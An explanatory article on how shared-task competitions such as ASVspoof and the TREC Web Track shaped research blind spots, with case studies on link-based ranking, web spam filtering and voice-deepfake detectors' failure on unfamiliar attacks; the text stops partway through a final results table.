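# How recurring shared-task competitions shape the blind spots of a research field

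## What a shared task is and why research fields adopt it

A shared task is a competition in which many teams attempt the same problem on the same data and organisers score every entry the same way. Most shared tasks recur every year or every few years, and each edition has its own data, rules and results. Researchers in speech recognition, machine translation, web search and computer vision have relied on them for decades to find out which methods work. The format also influences which problems a field works on, often without anyone intending it. A blind spot is a problem or threat that matters in practice but that a field neglects because its shared evaluations do not measure it.

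### The parts of a shared task

ASVspoof 5, a 2024 competition in detecting faked voices, has all the usual parts of a shared task. The task, as described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), was to give each speech recording a score that is high if the speech is genuine and low if a computer generated or altered it. The task was based on a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack. In the main track, the attacker collects recordings of a victim's voice from social media, clones the voice with public tools and posts the result, for instance to defame the victim.

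Teams built their systems on a training set of 18,797 genuine and 163,560 fake recordings, and compared versions of them on a smaller development set. The organisers withheld the answers to the test set, which held 680,774 recordings in the main track. They used eight faking methods for the training set, eight others for the development set and sixteen more for the test set, some of them variants of earlier ones, so that a system could score well only by recognising kinds of fake it had not been trained on.

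The competition had a "closed" condition, in which teams could train only on its data, and an "open" condition, which also allowed outside data and ready-made speech models. In the first phase, each team could submit four times a day, see its score on part of the test set and post that score to an anonymous leaderboard, a ranking of entries by score. In the second phase, which lasted a few days, each team could submit only once, and the organisers scored that entry on the whole test set. Fifty-four participants entered, and a ranking and a workshop followed.

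Scoring a detector takes two error rates, because a detector can fail in two ways. In ASVspoof a miss is a genuine recording that the system rejects, and a false alarm is a fake that it accepts. (Fields that treat the attack as the thing to detect use the words the other way round.) Suppose a test set holds 800 genuine recordings and 200 fakes, and a system accepts every recording whose number lies above some threshold. Moving the threshold trades one error against the other:

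| Threshold | Genuine rejected | Fakes accepted | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Error rate | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 | 30 | 5% | 15% | 7% | 0.245 |
| Higher | 64 | 16 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 0.232 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 200 | 0% | 100% | 20% | 1.000 |

The plain error rate is the share of all recordings that the system gets wrong. It depends on the mix of genuine and fake recordings, so a system that accepts everything has an error rate of only 20% here, because four recordings in five are genuine. The equal error rate, a common summary of a detector, is the value at which the miss rate and the false alarm rate are equal, which is 8% here. For the 2024 ranking the organisers used the weighted cost in the last column, which is 1.9 times the miss rate plus the false alarm rate. They got the 1.9 by assuming nineteen genuine recordings for every fake and treating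 an accepted fake as ten times as bad as a rejected genuine recording. By that measure the higher threshold is better than the lower one, although it makes more mistakes. Each entry's official score was its lowest weighted cost over all possible thresholds.

### One entry through a round

*ASASVIcomtech* (Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues, 2024) describes the entry of a team from Vicomtech, a Spanish research centre, and the University of Granada. The team first checked the training data for accidental differences between genuine and fake recordings. Genuine recordings lasted from 10 to 20 seconds while the fakes clustered around 11, and silence before the first word occurred only in genuine recordings and in two of the eight kinds of fake. A system could use either pattern to help detect fakes without learning anything about voices. The team therefore gave one of its systems fixed six-second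 excerpts and trimmed the silences for the other.

The closed-condition system disappointed its makers, with an equal error rate of 28.41% in the final test against 29.12% for one of the organisers' baseline systems. For the open condition, the team combined two speech models that other groups had already trained on large collections of recordings, and added data from the 2019 round and extra synthetic speech. This system's error rate was 0.65% in the first phase but 5.02% on the whole test set. Much of the error came from fakes made with YourTTS, a ready-made voice-cloning program, on which the rate was 16.10% even though the development set also contained YourTTS fakes. The organisers published the ranking under code names, and the team's scores match those of entry T06, which came seventh of 34 in the open condition. The winner's equal error rate was 2.59%.

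Other teams saw a similar drop in performance. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Brno University of Technology's open-condition system scored 3.05% on the development set and 9.28% on the test set. Without a withheld test set, neither team would have had reason to doubt its lower development-set figure.

The data stay in use after the round ends, and the 2024 scores are now out of date. A vendor's paper, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), reports an equal error rate of 0.14% on all 680,774 recordings and lists four other commercial detectors below 0.8%. Vendors do not work under the competition's entry rules, so their scores are only loosely comparable with those of the 2024 entrants. Still, detectors have little room left to improve on this test set, and a score on it cannot show how a detector would handle faking methods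 that appeared later.

### From Cranfield to DARPA

Librarians were the first to test rival search methods in this spirit. *On the history of evaluation in IR* (Robertson, 2008) traces the tradition to Cyril Cleverdon, librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, who ran two projects between 1958 and 1966. At the time, experts argued largely on philosophical grounds about how to index documents. Cleverdon put four indexing schemes into direct competition, each operated by specialists in that scheme. The differences were modest, and the scheme that came last moved to first place once the experimenters changed how its card index represented the entries.

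Cleverdon's second project produced what researchers now call a test collection, which consists of documents, search requests, and judgements of which documents answer which request. It had only 1,400 documents and 225 requests, according to Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*. Other groups reused it, and problems with reuse appeared early. Karen Spärck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist, ran her first experiments on the Cranfield collection alone, and some of the results failed to hold when she repeated the experiments on other collections.

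Common data did not amount to a shared task, though. As late as 1990, Voorhees writes, research groups made no concerted effort to use the same data and measures or to compare results across systems. In speech research, DARPA, the US defence research agency, pushed for this after a collapse of trust. John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired the committee whose 1966 report ended most American funding for machine translation. Three years later he published a letter accusing speech recognition researchers of relying on "glamour" and "deceit". The linguist Mark Liberman, who tells this story in his talk *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (2015), says neither field received US research funding between 1975 and 1986.

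Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, designed a speech programme to withstand Pierce's criticism. DARPA would publish the task and the measure in advance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency with no stake in the outcome, would score the results on shared data. When the results came out, participants would have to explain their methods to the sponsor and to one another. *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's obituary of the IBM researcher whose group already worked this way internally, dates the start of Wayne's programme to 1986. According to the abstract of a 2011 talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), DARPA has run most of its speech and language research through such "common task" problems since 1987. The abstract describes the scheme as an attempt to insure against fraud that proved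 extraordinarily effective at fostering technical communication. "Fraud" here seems to mean large promises to funders, as Pierce alleged, more than invented data.

Kenneth Church, who was a graduate student in the field in the late 1970s, agrees that funding helped drive the adoption of shared tasks. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) opens with the claim that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

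### What a field gains

The most obvious benefit of a shared task is that it makes results comparable. Liberman checked the papers at a 1983 conference on applied language processing and found that none of the 34 presentations had a published data set or a formal measure. At the main computational linguistics meeting of 2010, all 274 presentations used published data and published evaluation methods.

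A shared task also makes a field easier to enter. A newcomer gets a defined problem, the data and the scoring software without having to build them, and Liberman reports that many groups joined DARPA's evaluations without DARPA money. Some researchers had complained that the regular tests put them back in first grade, but once the scoring software was public, they began testing themselves every hour. Methods also spread faster, because teams that did well had to explain how. At TREC, the search competition that NIST runs, registered participants get early access to each other's papers in return for taking part, according to NIST's guide for newcomers, *TREC Lingo*.

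Scores from different years can't be compared to see whether systems improved, because each round uses different data. To measure improvement, the SMART group at Cornell University kept a frozen copy of the search system it entered in each of the first eight years of TREC, then ran all eight versions on all eight test collections. The latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest on every collection. This test covered only one group's system, but Voorhees notes that SMART's results consistently tracked those of other entrants.

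It is less certain how much of the progress is due to the format. Liberman also credits the growth of digital text, better statistical methods and faster computers, and judges the change of research culture only "probably more important". He is not a disinterested source, since he founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies data for many of these evaluations. There is also no comparable field without shared tasks to serve as a control. The claims about comparability and ease of entry require less trust, because they follow almost directly from how the format works.

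### Five series

NIST has run TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, every year since 1992. Teams submit ranked lists of documents for a set of search requests, human assessors judge which documents are relevant, and NIST scores the lists. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference (TREC 2025)* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) covers the latest completed edition, and NIST's *Call for Participation* (2026) lists seven tracks for the next one. NIST does not name a winner and forbids entrants to advertise their results.

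An academic consortium runs ASVspoof, which began in 2015 and had further rounds in 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2024. Entrants build detectors of faked speech. In some tracks, the score also reflects how well a detector protects a speaker verification system, software that checks whether speakers are who they claim to be.

DARPA's prize challenges, which began in 2004, are separate from Wayne's language programmes. Teams bring working systems to a public event and compete for cash. The first challenges were for driverless vehicles, and later ones were for programs that find and repair security flaws. DARPA scores the systems on what they accomplish under the event's rules.

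University researchers ran the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge every year from 2010 to 2017. In its best-known task, a program had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

Kaggle, founded in 2010 and part of Google since 2017, runs competitions for firms, public bodies and researchers, who supply the data and choose how entries are scored. During a competition, entrants typically see a leaderboard based on one part of the test set, and the rest decides the final ranking.

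### Three kinds of blind spot

Voorhees says that a search system must succeed on the abstract task of a test collection to be useful, but that this success is not sufficient. Robertson describes a tradeoff in laboratory experiments, which give reliable comparisons because the experimenter removes real-world complications, some of which may matter. A field can lose sight of a problem at several points in this process, and the remedy depends on the point at which that happens.

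A shared task may *omit* a problem. Before 2024, no round of ASVspoof included adversarial attacks, in which the attacker passes a fake through a filter designed to mislead the detector or the speaker verification system. An entrant's ranking therefore did not depend on whether its system could withstand such filters. The organisers added these attacks to the test set in 2024.

A problem may instead be *masked*, meaning that it is in the task but the data or the judging hides the failure. In the 2019 ASVspoof data, the silence at the start of a recording gave a clue to whether it was genuine, so a detector could do well without having learned much about fake speech. At TREC, assessors usually read only the documents that at least one entrant ranked highly, so a relevant document that every system overlooks counts as irrelevant. Adding new threats to the task does not help with a masked problem.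 Somebody has to inspect the data or the judgements, as the Vicomtech and Granada team did before it built anything.

Finally, a problem may be *unrewarded*: people know about it and may even measure it, but they get no credit for solving it. Anyone who uses a voice detector must set its threshold beforehand, so its outputs need a stable meaning, which is called calibration. In 2024 the ASVspoof organisers encouraged calibrated outputs for the first time and published each entry's error score at a threshold fixed in advance. But they ranked entries by their error score at the best possible threshold, and calibration cannot change that score. Three of the top four entries in the open condition, including the winner, had an error score of 1.0 at the fixed threshold, the same as a system that accepts every recording. Wang and colleagues explain that the top systems had squeezed their outputs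 into the range from 0 to 1, which lies entirely above that threshold, so they accepted every fake. The Vicomtech and Granada entry, which its makers had calibrated, had an error score of 0.22 at the fixed threshold but finished seventh.

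## How the choice of task hid the value of links and the problem of spam in web search

In 1999 TREC added a Web Track, in which teams searched collections of web pages. For two years its results suggested that links between pages did not help rank them, although Google and other search engines relied on links. The main reason was the task, which came from research on newspaper archives and differed from much of what people do on the web. For most of the following decade, TREC's web collections also contained little spam, so a team's score hardly depended on how well its system resisted spam.

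A search engine can use links in two ways. It can treat each link as a recommendation and favour pages that many others link to. PageRank, the method associated with Google, is a refined version of this. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, so a page with a score of 0.6 and three outgoing links passes 0.2 to each, before scaling. Every page also receives a small fixed amount, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle. A search engine can also use anchor text, the clickable words of a link. If many pages link to a company's site using the company's name, an engine can find the site by that name even if its front page is only a picture.

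### Two rounds without a benefit

The track began with TREC's standard "ad hoc" task, in which teams had to find as many relevant pages as possible for each topic. Assessors judged each page by its text alone and marked it either relevant or not relevant.

*The Very Large Collection and Web Tracks* (Hawking and Craswell, 2004), written by the track's organisers, reviews the results of the 1999 Small Web Task, in which 17 teams searched about 250,000 pages and submitted 44 runs (a run is one complete set of ranked lists). Twenty of the runs used links. Most of these scored almost the same as the matching text-only run, usually slightly lower, and the few that differed greatly all scored lower. Two teams looked for a correlation between a page's relevance and its link scores and found none. The organisers' team calculated PageRank for all 18.5 million pages of a larger collection, and according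 to NIST's *Proceedings* (1999) it brought no benefit there either.

One suspected reason that links had helped so little was that few of them joined different sites. Gurrin and Smeaton's *Improving the Evaluation of Web Search Systems* reports that only 2,797 of the small collection's 1,166,702 links, or 0.24%, did so. The rest were mostly for moving around within a site, and researchers generally considered such links weaker evidence of a page's worth. For 2000 the organisers therefore selected 1.69 million pages so as to preserve as many links between sites as possible. They also had assessors separate highly relevant pages from merely relevant ones. The gains from links were still inconsistent and at best very small, even when the scoring strongly favoured the highly relevant pages.

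By then teams were losing interest in links, and the shared task had given them a reason to work on something else. The share of runs that used links fell from 20 of 44 in 1999 to 27 of 105 in 2000, and Hawking and Craswell write that teams pursued the idea less vigorously again in 2001.

### Why the task favoured text

Under the 1999 rules, all pages with relevant text counted equally, but links are most useful for picking out the most valuable of many relevant pages. In Hawking and Craswell's example, a web user searching for "space exploration" would probably prefer NASA's home page to a news story about cuts in NASA's budget, but an assessor looking for relevant text might well prefer the story. The assessors could not see images or follow links, so a page whose value lay in the pages it linked to could count as irrelevant.

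The scoring also rewarded results that would annoy a real user. Amit Singhal and Marcin Kaszkiel, then at AT&T Labs, tried a TREC-style system on the query "new york city subway". Eighteen of the first twenty results came from a single site, and the user who posed the query judged all eighteen relevant. By TREC's measure this was an excellent result. Most commercial engines would have listed that site once and filled the other places with pages from other sites. Some of those pages would probably have been irrelevant, so the engines would have scored lower.

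So it is less surprising that TREC systems beat the commercial engines on this task. In one comparison, five public search engines all scored below the median TREC entry. Another weakness of the comparison was that the engines searched a larger and more recent copy of the web than the TREC systems did.

### The search companies' objection

At an industry meeting in April 2000, Hawking and Chris Buckley, another TREC researcher, argued that search companies should adopt TREC's methods. They faced a panel of Larry Page of Google, Eric Brewer of Inktomi, Andrei Broder of AltaVista, Marc Krellenstein of Northern Light and Jan Pedersen, who had recently left InfoSeek. The panelists replied that most web searches were not attempts to gather a range of relevant information. They also wanted judgements to have several grades and to use criteria that suited what the searcher was trying to do. Hawking,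 who was not a neutral witness, remembers the debate as valuable to both sides. Koolen and Kamps, in *The Importance of Anchor Text for Ad Hoc Search Revisited*, repeat a less friendly account, in which Page called the whole formal evaluation process "irrelevant".

The panel's claim about "most" searches was plausible, but there was little public evidence for it. Singhal and Kaszkiel (2001), in *A Case Study in Web Search using TREC Algorithms*, knew of no published study that sorted real queries by purpose. They searched 2,477,283 queries from a few hours of traffic on the Excite search engine and found that only 14,603 (0.6%) explicitly asked for a "home page", "web page" or "web site". Many other people who typed a company's name presumably wanted its site too.

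They drew 100 queries from this set and AT&T's own logs, each with one correct answer, such as the site of Brigham Young University. They ran them on four commercial engines (AltaVista's Raging, Excite, Google and Lycos) and on their own version of a leading TREC method, which had matched the best entrants on TREC's earlier tasks. The TREC method searched 17.8 million freshly collected pages, plus any page that an engine had returned in its top ten, so it could not fail just because the right page was missing.

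The best engine put the right site first for 81 of the 100 queries, and the full TREC method did so for 22. The best engine had the site in its first ten results for 94 queries, the full TREC method for 50, and a simpler version of the TREC method for 60. The full version takes the first results of a search, adds frequent words from them to the query and searches again. This usually improved scores at TREC, but here it lowered them. It turned a search for "horizon blue cross blue shield", a health insurer in New Jersey, into a general search about health insurance and lost the insurer's site.

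The gap is too large to be explained by chance on a few queries, but it doesn't isolate the value of links, because commercial engines differed from the TREC method in many ways. The two best engines also used RealNames, a service that matched names directly to home pages, for 28 and 36 of the queries. Singhal and Kaszkiel write that the engines would still have a very large lead without those queries. Both authors had moved to Google by the time the paper appeared.

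*Effective Site Finding Using Link Anchor Information* (Craswell, Hawking and Robertson, 2001) reports a cleaner test. The researchers, two of whom were organisers of the track, compared ranking by anchor text with ranking by page content, again for finding a particular site. They found anchor text twice as effective over three sets of 100 queries.

The track added a task of this kind in 2001. Teams received 145 short descriptions, such as "HKUST Computer Science Dept.", and had to find the matching home page. The score for each query was one divided by the rank of the first correct answer, so a home page in second place earned 0.5 and one in tenth place earned 0.1. Anchor text now helped a great deal, as did the form of the web address, since home pages tend to have short addresses. The best entry, from the Dutch research organisation TNO and the University of Twente, estimated how likely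 each type of address was to belong to a home page. Hawking and Craswell say nobody had published that method before, so the task led to a discovery as well as confirming what search companies already knew.

Link counts and PageRank were less successful. Upstill, Craswell and Hawking, in *Query-independent evidence in home page finding*, later tested both on five sets of queries. Under ideal conditions, both measures improved on a system that used only page content, but neither reliably improved on one that already used anchor text, so most of the value of links for finding home pages came from that text.

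### The task or the data?

Results from the homepage task can't show how much links matter on the web as a whole, because its designers expected links to help. A NIST slide, TREC's *Web Homepage Finding Task*, introduces it as a "realistic task that benefits from links". But the results help separate two explanations for why links had failed to help in earlier tasks. Hawking and Craswell blame the task, while Gurrin and Smeaton mainly blame the shortage of links between sites. The 2001 homepage task used the same 1.69 million pages as the topic tasks of 2000 and 2001. Links were very useful for finding home pages in this collection but of little or no use for finding relevant text, and a shortage of links cannot explain that difference.

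The data also mattered. Gurrin and Smeaton extracted the 120,494 pages that had links to or from other sites, which raised the average number of incoming links from other sites from 0.1 to 1.43 per page. On this subset, some link methods slightly improved the top results of topic searches. The evidence is weak because only 36 queries still had relevant pages, with an average of seven each.

In 2010, Koolen and Kamps kept the topic task but had far better data: 50 million pages from ClueWeb09, which TREC had introduced the year before. The estimated share of relevant pages among the first 30 results was 56% for a system that searched only anchor text and 31% for one that searched only page content. Anchor text alone missed many relevant pages further down, but a combination of the two beat page content alone on overall quality too. Many pages that the anchor-text system found had no relevance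 judgement, so the exact figures are uncertain. A stricter measure, based only on the rank of the first page known to be relevant, also favoured anchor text.

They then removed parts of the data to see what had changed since 1999. With only 3% of the links left, anchor text still gave better top results than page content. When they removed half of the pages instead, anchor text lost its advantage. The size of the collection seems to have mattered more than the density of links, which counts against both Gurrin and Smeaton's explanation and the view that the task was the whole problem. Simple counts of incoming links made the results worse even on this large collection, much as PageRank had failed to help with topic searches in 1999.

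The early experiments were therefore sound for what they tested. Many teams tried many methods and consistently found that links added little to topic searches on collections of that size. The mistake was to treat this as a finding about web search. NIST avoided it in its 1999 overview, warning that links might work better with other types of query or other relevance judgements. Hawking and three colleagues were less careful in another paper that year, quoted by Singhal and Kaszkiel, in which they suggested that the rankings of public search engines were "by no means state-of-the-art". By 2004 Hawking and Craswell accepted that their method had not represented typical web search, which they had meant to study.

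This mainly hurt researchers outside the search companies, who relied on TREC results to decide which ideas were worth pursuing. The companies probably lost little, since they had their own evidence that links worked.

### Spam and the limits of a fixed collection

Web spam consists of pages made to deceive search engines into showing them. Some spammers stuff a page with popular search terms, often in text that readers can't see. Others build link farms, large groups of pages that link to one another to raise their PageRank. A system that ranks pages by text alone is easy to deceive. Hawking and Craswell remark that a page containing nothing but "information retrieval" repeated a hundred times would almost certainly come first in a purely text-based search for that phrase.

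The organisers knew about the problem. Broder coined the term "adversarial information retrieval" in 2000 and spoke about it at that year's TREC. But Hawking and Craswell argued that the Web Track could not study spam properly, because everyone searched the same fixed set of pages. On the live web, spammers study an engine's defences and adapt to them. When an engine learns to detect hidden text, for example, they switch to another technique. The pages in a test collection don't change after the crawl, so researchers can't use them to see how spammers would respond to a new defence.

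The argument is right about adaptation, but a fixed collection can still contain the spam that existed when it was collected. *Efficient and effective spam filtering and re-ranking for large web datasets* (Cormack, Smucker and Clarke, 2011) describes TREC's earlier web collections as largely free of spam. From 2002 the Web Track used pages from the US government's .gov domain, and so did a later track on larger collections.

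The scarcity of junk pages may also have hidden part of the value of links. Koolen and Kamps point out that link counts help to separate good pages from junk, so they are less useful in a collection with little junk. Hawking and Craswell found that simple link counts worked about as well as PageRank on the webs of single organisations, where spam is not an issue. That comparison could not show whether PageRank would be harder to manipulate than link counts.

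TREC did address spam in some of its tracks. In the mid-2000s it had a separate track for e-mail spam filters. Its Blog Track used a collection in which known spam blogs made up about 16% of the material. Spam accounted for about 10% of what the systems retrieved from that collection, and removing it made little difference to how the systems ranked against one another. Outside TREC, a series of Web Spam Challenges tested how well programs could identify spam sites. But according to Cormack and colleagues, no one had measured how much web spam damages search results or how much of that damage a filter would repair.

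### What ClueWeb09 revealed

ClueWeb09, a collection of about a billion pages gathered from the general web in early 2009, made that measurement possible. The revived Web Track used the English half that year. Some teams searched all 500 million English pages, and others searched the subset of 50 million that Koolen and Kamps also used. On average, 2.5 of the first ten results were relevant on the full English set, against 3.8 on the subset, although earlier research suggested that a larger collection should give better top results.

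Cormack, Smucker and Clarke had entered as two separate teams and inspected samples of their own top-ten results. On the full English set, 81% of one team's sampled results and 64% of the other's were spam. On the subset, the shares were 64% and 46%. These figures describe what two text-based systems retrieved, and the share of spam in the whole collection may be quite different. The figures also depend on a broad definition of spam that includes worthless pages whose makers may not have meant to deceive.

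Their filter looked only at which four-character strings occurred in a page. Its design had done well in TREC's 2007 e-mail spam task. They trained three versions on different examples. One used labelled British pages from 2006, and another used the 756 results that one of the teams had inspected. For the third, they ran 1,000 of the most popular search queries of 2008 and assumed that the first ten results for each were all spam. Combining the three scores worked best.

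They then took every run submitted for the main task and removed any page that the combined filter ranked among the 70% most likely to be spam. On the full English set, the average number of relevant pages in the first ten rose from 2.5 to about 4.2, and 36 of the 37 runs improved. The exception consisted entirely of Wikipedia pages. One of their own runs, a basic text search, had been the worst of all at 0.8. Filtering raised it to 4.4, above the best unfiltered run's 4.1.

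| Run on the full English set | Relevant in first ten, unfiltered | Relevant in first ten, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 37 runs | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Basic text search (worst unfiltered) | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Best unfiltered run | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Wikipedia pages only | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The filtered figures are estimates, because filtering moved unjudged pages up the rankings, but three other estimation methods led to the same conclusion. The filter may have been partly detecting poor quality in general. Cormack and colleagues think this is unlikely, and that it would do no harm if true.

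Spam filtering's effect on the ranking of systems is more troubling than its effect on their average score. On the full English set, the correlation between runs' scores before and after filtering was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. The original ranking seems to have depended heavily on how much spam each system let through, so someone who used it to choose the best method of matching queries to pages could easily have chosen wrongly. The collection exposed this serious weakness because it contained real spam, even though it was fixed and involved no adaptive attacker.

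The version of the filter trained on British pages from 2006 still recognised spam from 2009 very well. Given one spam page and one good page from the sampled results on the full English set, it would rate the spam page as more likely to be spam about 94% of the time. This result does not establish that spam changes slowly, or how long the filter would keep working if search engines adopted it, because spammers in 2009 were trying to get past commercial search engines and had no reason to evade a filter that no search engine was using.

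## How organisers' choice of attacks limits what voice-fraud detectors learn

The organisers of ASVspoof, a series of competitions in detecting faked speech, make the attacks themselves or ask other researchers to make them, whereas the spam in ClueWeb09 came from real spammers. A high score therefore shows that a detector can recognise the attacks the organisers chose. Since the first round in 2015, detectors have caught familiar kinds of fake far more reliably than unfamiliar ones, and they often fail on recordings from outside the series.

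### Speaker verification and spoofing

Some banks and call centres use speaker verification to check who is calling. A new customer records some speech, and the software turns it into a list of numbers that describes the voice. When a caller later claims to be that customer, the software makes a new list from the call and accepts the caller if the two lists are similar enough.

Spoofing is an attempt to get past this check with an artificial imitation or a recording of the customer's voice. An attacker can generate speech in the customer's voice from text (speech synthesis), alter their own speech to sound like the customer (voice conversion), or play back a recording of the customer (replay).

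Verification software is much better at rejecting ordinary impostors than cloned voices. The system that the ASVspoof organisers used in 2024 had an equal error rate of 5% when the impostors spoke in their own voices, and Wang and colleagues report much higher rates for cloned voices. King (2026) writes in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that early verification systems were highly vulnerable even to poor synthetic speech, because the synthesis and verification programs used very similar statistical models of a voice.

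Verification systems therefore need a countermeasure, a separate detector that classifies speech as genuine or fake, whoever it seems to come from. ASVspoof is mainly a competition to build countermeasures.

### Five rounds of attacks

The assumptions about what attackers could do changed from round to round. King, who directs a speech research centre at the University of Edinburgh, gives the number of teams for each of the first four rounds, and Wang and colleagues give the number for 2024.

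| Round | What the attacker does | Teams | Left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Imitates the customer by synthesis or conversion | 16 | Replay |
| 2017 | Replays a recording of the customer | 49 | Synthesis and conversion |
| 2019 | Uses synthesis, conversion or replay, in separate tasks | 63 | Most noise, compression and phone-line effects |
| 2021 | Does the same, with fakes sent over phone lines, or posts compressed fakes online | 54 | Adversarial attacks |
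| 2024 | Clones a voice, then sends the fake down a phone line or posts it online, sometimes after adversarial filtering | 54 | Replay; languages other than English |

The organisers knew about the problem of unfamiliar attacks from the start. *STC Anti-spoofing Systems for the ASVspoof 2015 Challenge*, a 2015 entry, says the competition was set up because most countermeasures depended on training data for one type of attack, although a defender usually doesn't know which type to expect. The organisers therefore made ten attacks, kept five of them out of the training data and used all ten in the test, as *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) explains.

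King reports that detectors caught the five familiar attacks almost perfectly but did very poorly on one of the new ones, a synthesis system built with the open-source program MaryTTS. It used unit selection, which joins short pieces of recorded human speech. Other attacks used a vocoder, a program that builds sound from a description of its pitch and frequencies. *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) describes vocoder attacks as less of a threat to countermeasures. King attributes the poor result on MaryTTS to detectors having been fitted to small signal-processing traces of the systems in the training data. If the organisers had left MaryTTS out, the 2015 results would probably have made the problem look much closer to solved.

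The 2017 round dealt only with replay. Replayed speech is real speech, so the only clues come from the recording equipment, the loudspeaker and the room. An attacker with good equipment and a quiet room leaves few clues. The best entry combined several detection methods, but researchers later found flaws in the data that made some recordings trivial to classify.

In 2019 the organisers brought back speech synthesis and voice conversion attacks, and used computer simulations of replay attacks, which let them control the acoustics. Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2019*, reported promising results on simulated replay but substantially worse results on real replayed recordings, most likely because the real ones contained background noise. They also found that a few attacks or acoustic environments largely determined a system's overall performance.

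*ASVspoof 2021* (2022), written by the organisers, acknowledges that earlier data had been relatively free of noise, compression and transmission effects. For the 2021 round, the organisers passed speech through telephone systems and compressed it, and they added a deepfake task that involved no speaker verification. The best deepfake detector improved steadily during the 42 days in which teams could test their systems on part of the data. On day 43 it was tested on the final set, which contained new attacks and new kinds of compression. Its error rate jumped above its first-day level, according to *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025). King says that all the deepfake detectors in that round performed badly on unfamiliar attacks, and that almost all relied on clues in the silences.

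Earlier rounds took genuine speech from about 100 people recorded in an echo-free chamber. In 2024 the organisers used audiobook readings by more than 4,000 people, who recorded themselves on many different devices. The attacks again included MaryTTS. Two detector designs that had done well on earlier ASVspoof data had equal error rates of 29% and 36% on the new data. In the closed condition, 27 of the 31 entries outranked both, and the best had an error rate of 8.61%. Wang and colleagues report that, in a later evaluation, detectors performed worse under adversarial attacks and on speech that had passed through a neural codec, which compresses audio with a neural network.

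### Tuning attacks against a stand-in

Before 2024 the organisers checked only that their attacks fooled a verification system. A real attacker also has to fool the detector, if there is one, and can keep adjusting a fake until it gets through. For ASVspoof 5 the organisers imitated this with surrogate detectors that the makers of the attacks could test their work on.

The organisers divided the speakers into three groups. One set of contributors built speech synthesisers from the first group's recordings, and the organisers used the resulting fakes to train the surrogate countermeasures. Other contributors cloned voices from the second group, tested the clones on the surrogates and used the scores to tune their systems. These contributors then cloned speakers from the third group with the tuned systems, producing the fakes in the development and test sets. Some of the test fakes also went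 through adversarial filters called Malafide, which targets countermeasures, and Malacopula, which targets speaker verification.

It is hard to tell how much stronger the tuning made the attacks, because Wang and colleagues do not compare tuned and untuned versions. They suggest that both the stronger attacks and the lower recording quality may explain why the two established detectors, AASIST and RawNet2, did so badly. Those results also call for caution because the two detectors have the same designs as two of the surrogates, so the contributors had in effect tuned their attacks against them. Most of the leading open-condition entries used large pre-trained speech models instead, and Wang and colleagues list no detector of that kind among the surrogates, so the attacks may have been tuned against the wrong kind of detector.

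The effect of the adversarial filters is also uncertain. Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026), in *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested a detector whose error rate was 0.86% on the development set and 11.03% on the test set. They attribute the increase to adversarial attacks alone. But the test set also introduced compression and different speech generators, so their comparison cannot separate these causes.

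A more basic limitation is that the surrogates never changed. The second group of contributors only had to beat detectors that had not been trained on any of their fakes. A bank that discovered a new kind of fraud would retrain its detector, and the attackers would respond in turn. ASVspoof 5 covered only the first step of that exchange. Its attacks have also stayed the same since 2024, although detectors have improved and a competent attacker would by now be using something else. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* reports that the company's detector recognises at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the 16 test attacks, including those made with both filters.

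### Tests on real fakes and newer generators

In 2022 Nicolas Müller and colleagues published In-The-Wild, a set of genuine recordings of public figures and fakes of them that the team had found online. According to Beheshti and colleagues, detectors with nearly perfect results on ASVspoof data had error rates above 30% on these recordings. AASIST, for example, has an equal error rate of 0.83% on the 2019 ASVspoof test set and 34.8% on In-The-Wild.

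A larger collection, Deepfake-Eval-2024, contains 56.5 hours of audio, as well as video and images, gathered in 2024 from social media, deepfake detection platforms and public submissions. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC of leading audio detectors was about half as high on this collection as on earlier tests. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine recording, so a detector whose AUC falls from nearly 1 to 0.5 is doing no better than chance.

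These two collections are realistic, but they can't show why detectors fail, because their recordings differ from ASVspoof's in microphones, compression and background noise as well as in how the fakes were made. *AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea by testing one popular detector, trained only on the 2019 ASVspoof data, on 31 datasets. The detector classified more than 90% of recordings correctly on the 2019 and 2021 test sets. On datasets of speech from newer kinds of generator, its accuracy ranged from 96% down to 42%, and on one set of Japanese speech it was 26%. Zhu and colleagues fixed its threshold beforehand, as a user would have to, so some of these errors may come from a badly placed threshold rather than an inability to tell real speech from fake.

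The detector also made the opposite error, labelling 82% of genuine recordings as fake after speech-enhancement software had cleaned them up. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such detectors look for traces of neural processing. That would work on ASVspoof data, where the traces usually mean a recording is fake, but video calls also put genuine speech through noise-removal software.

Other researchers have tested detectors on the latest generators. Singh and colleagues made 4,000 recordings with each of three recent speech generators and measured the equal error rates of three published detector designs:

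| Detector | Dia2 | Maya1 | MeloTTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-MesoNet | 27.20% | 35.95% | 17.05% |
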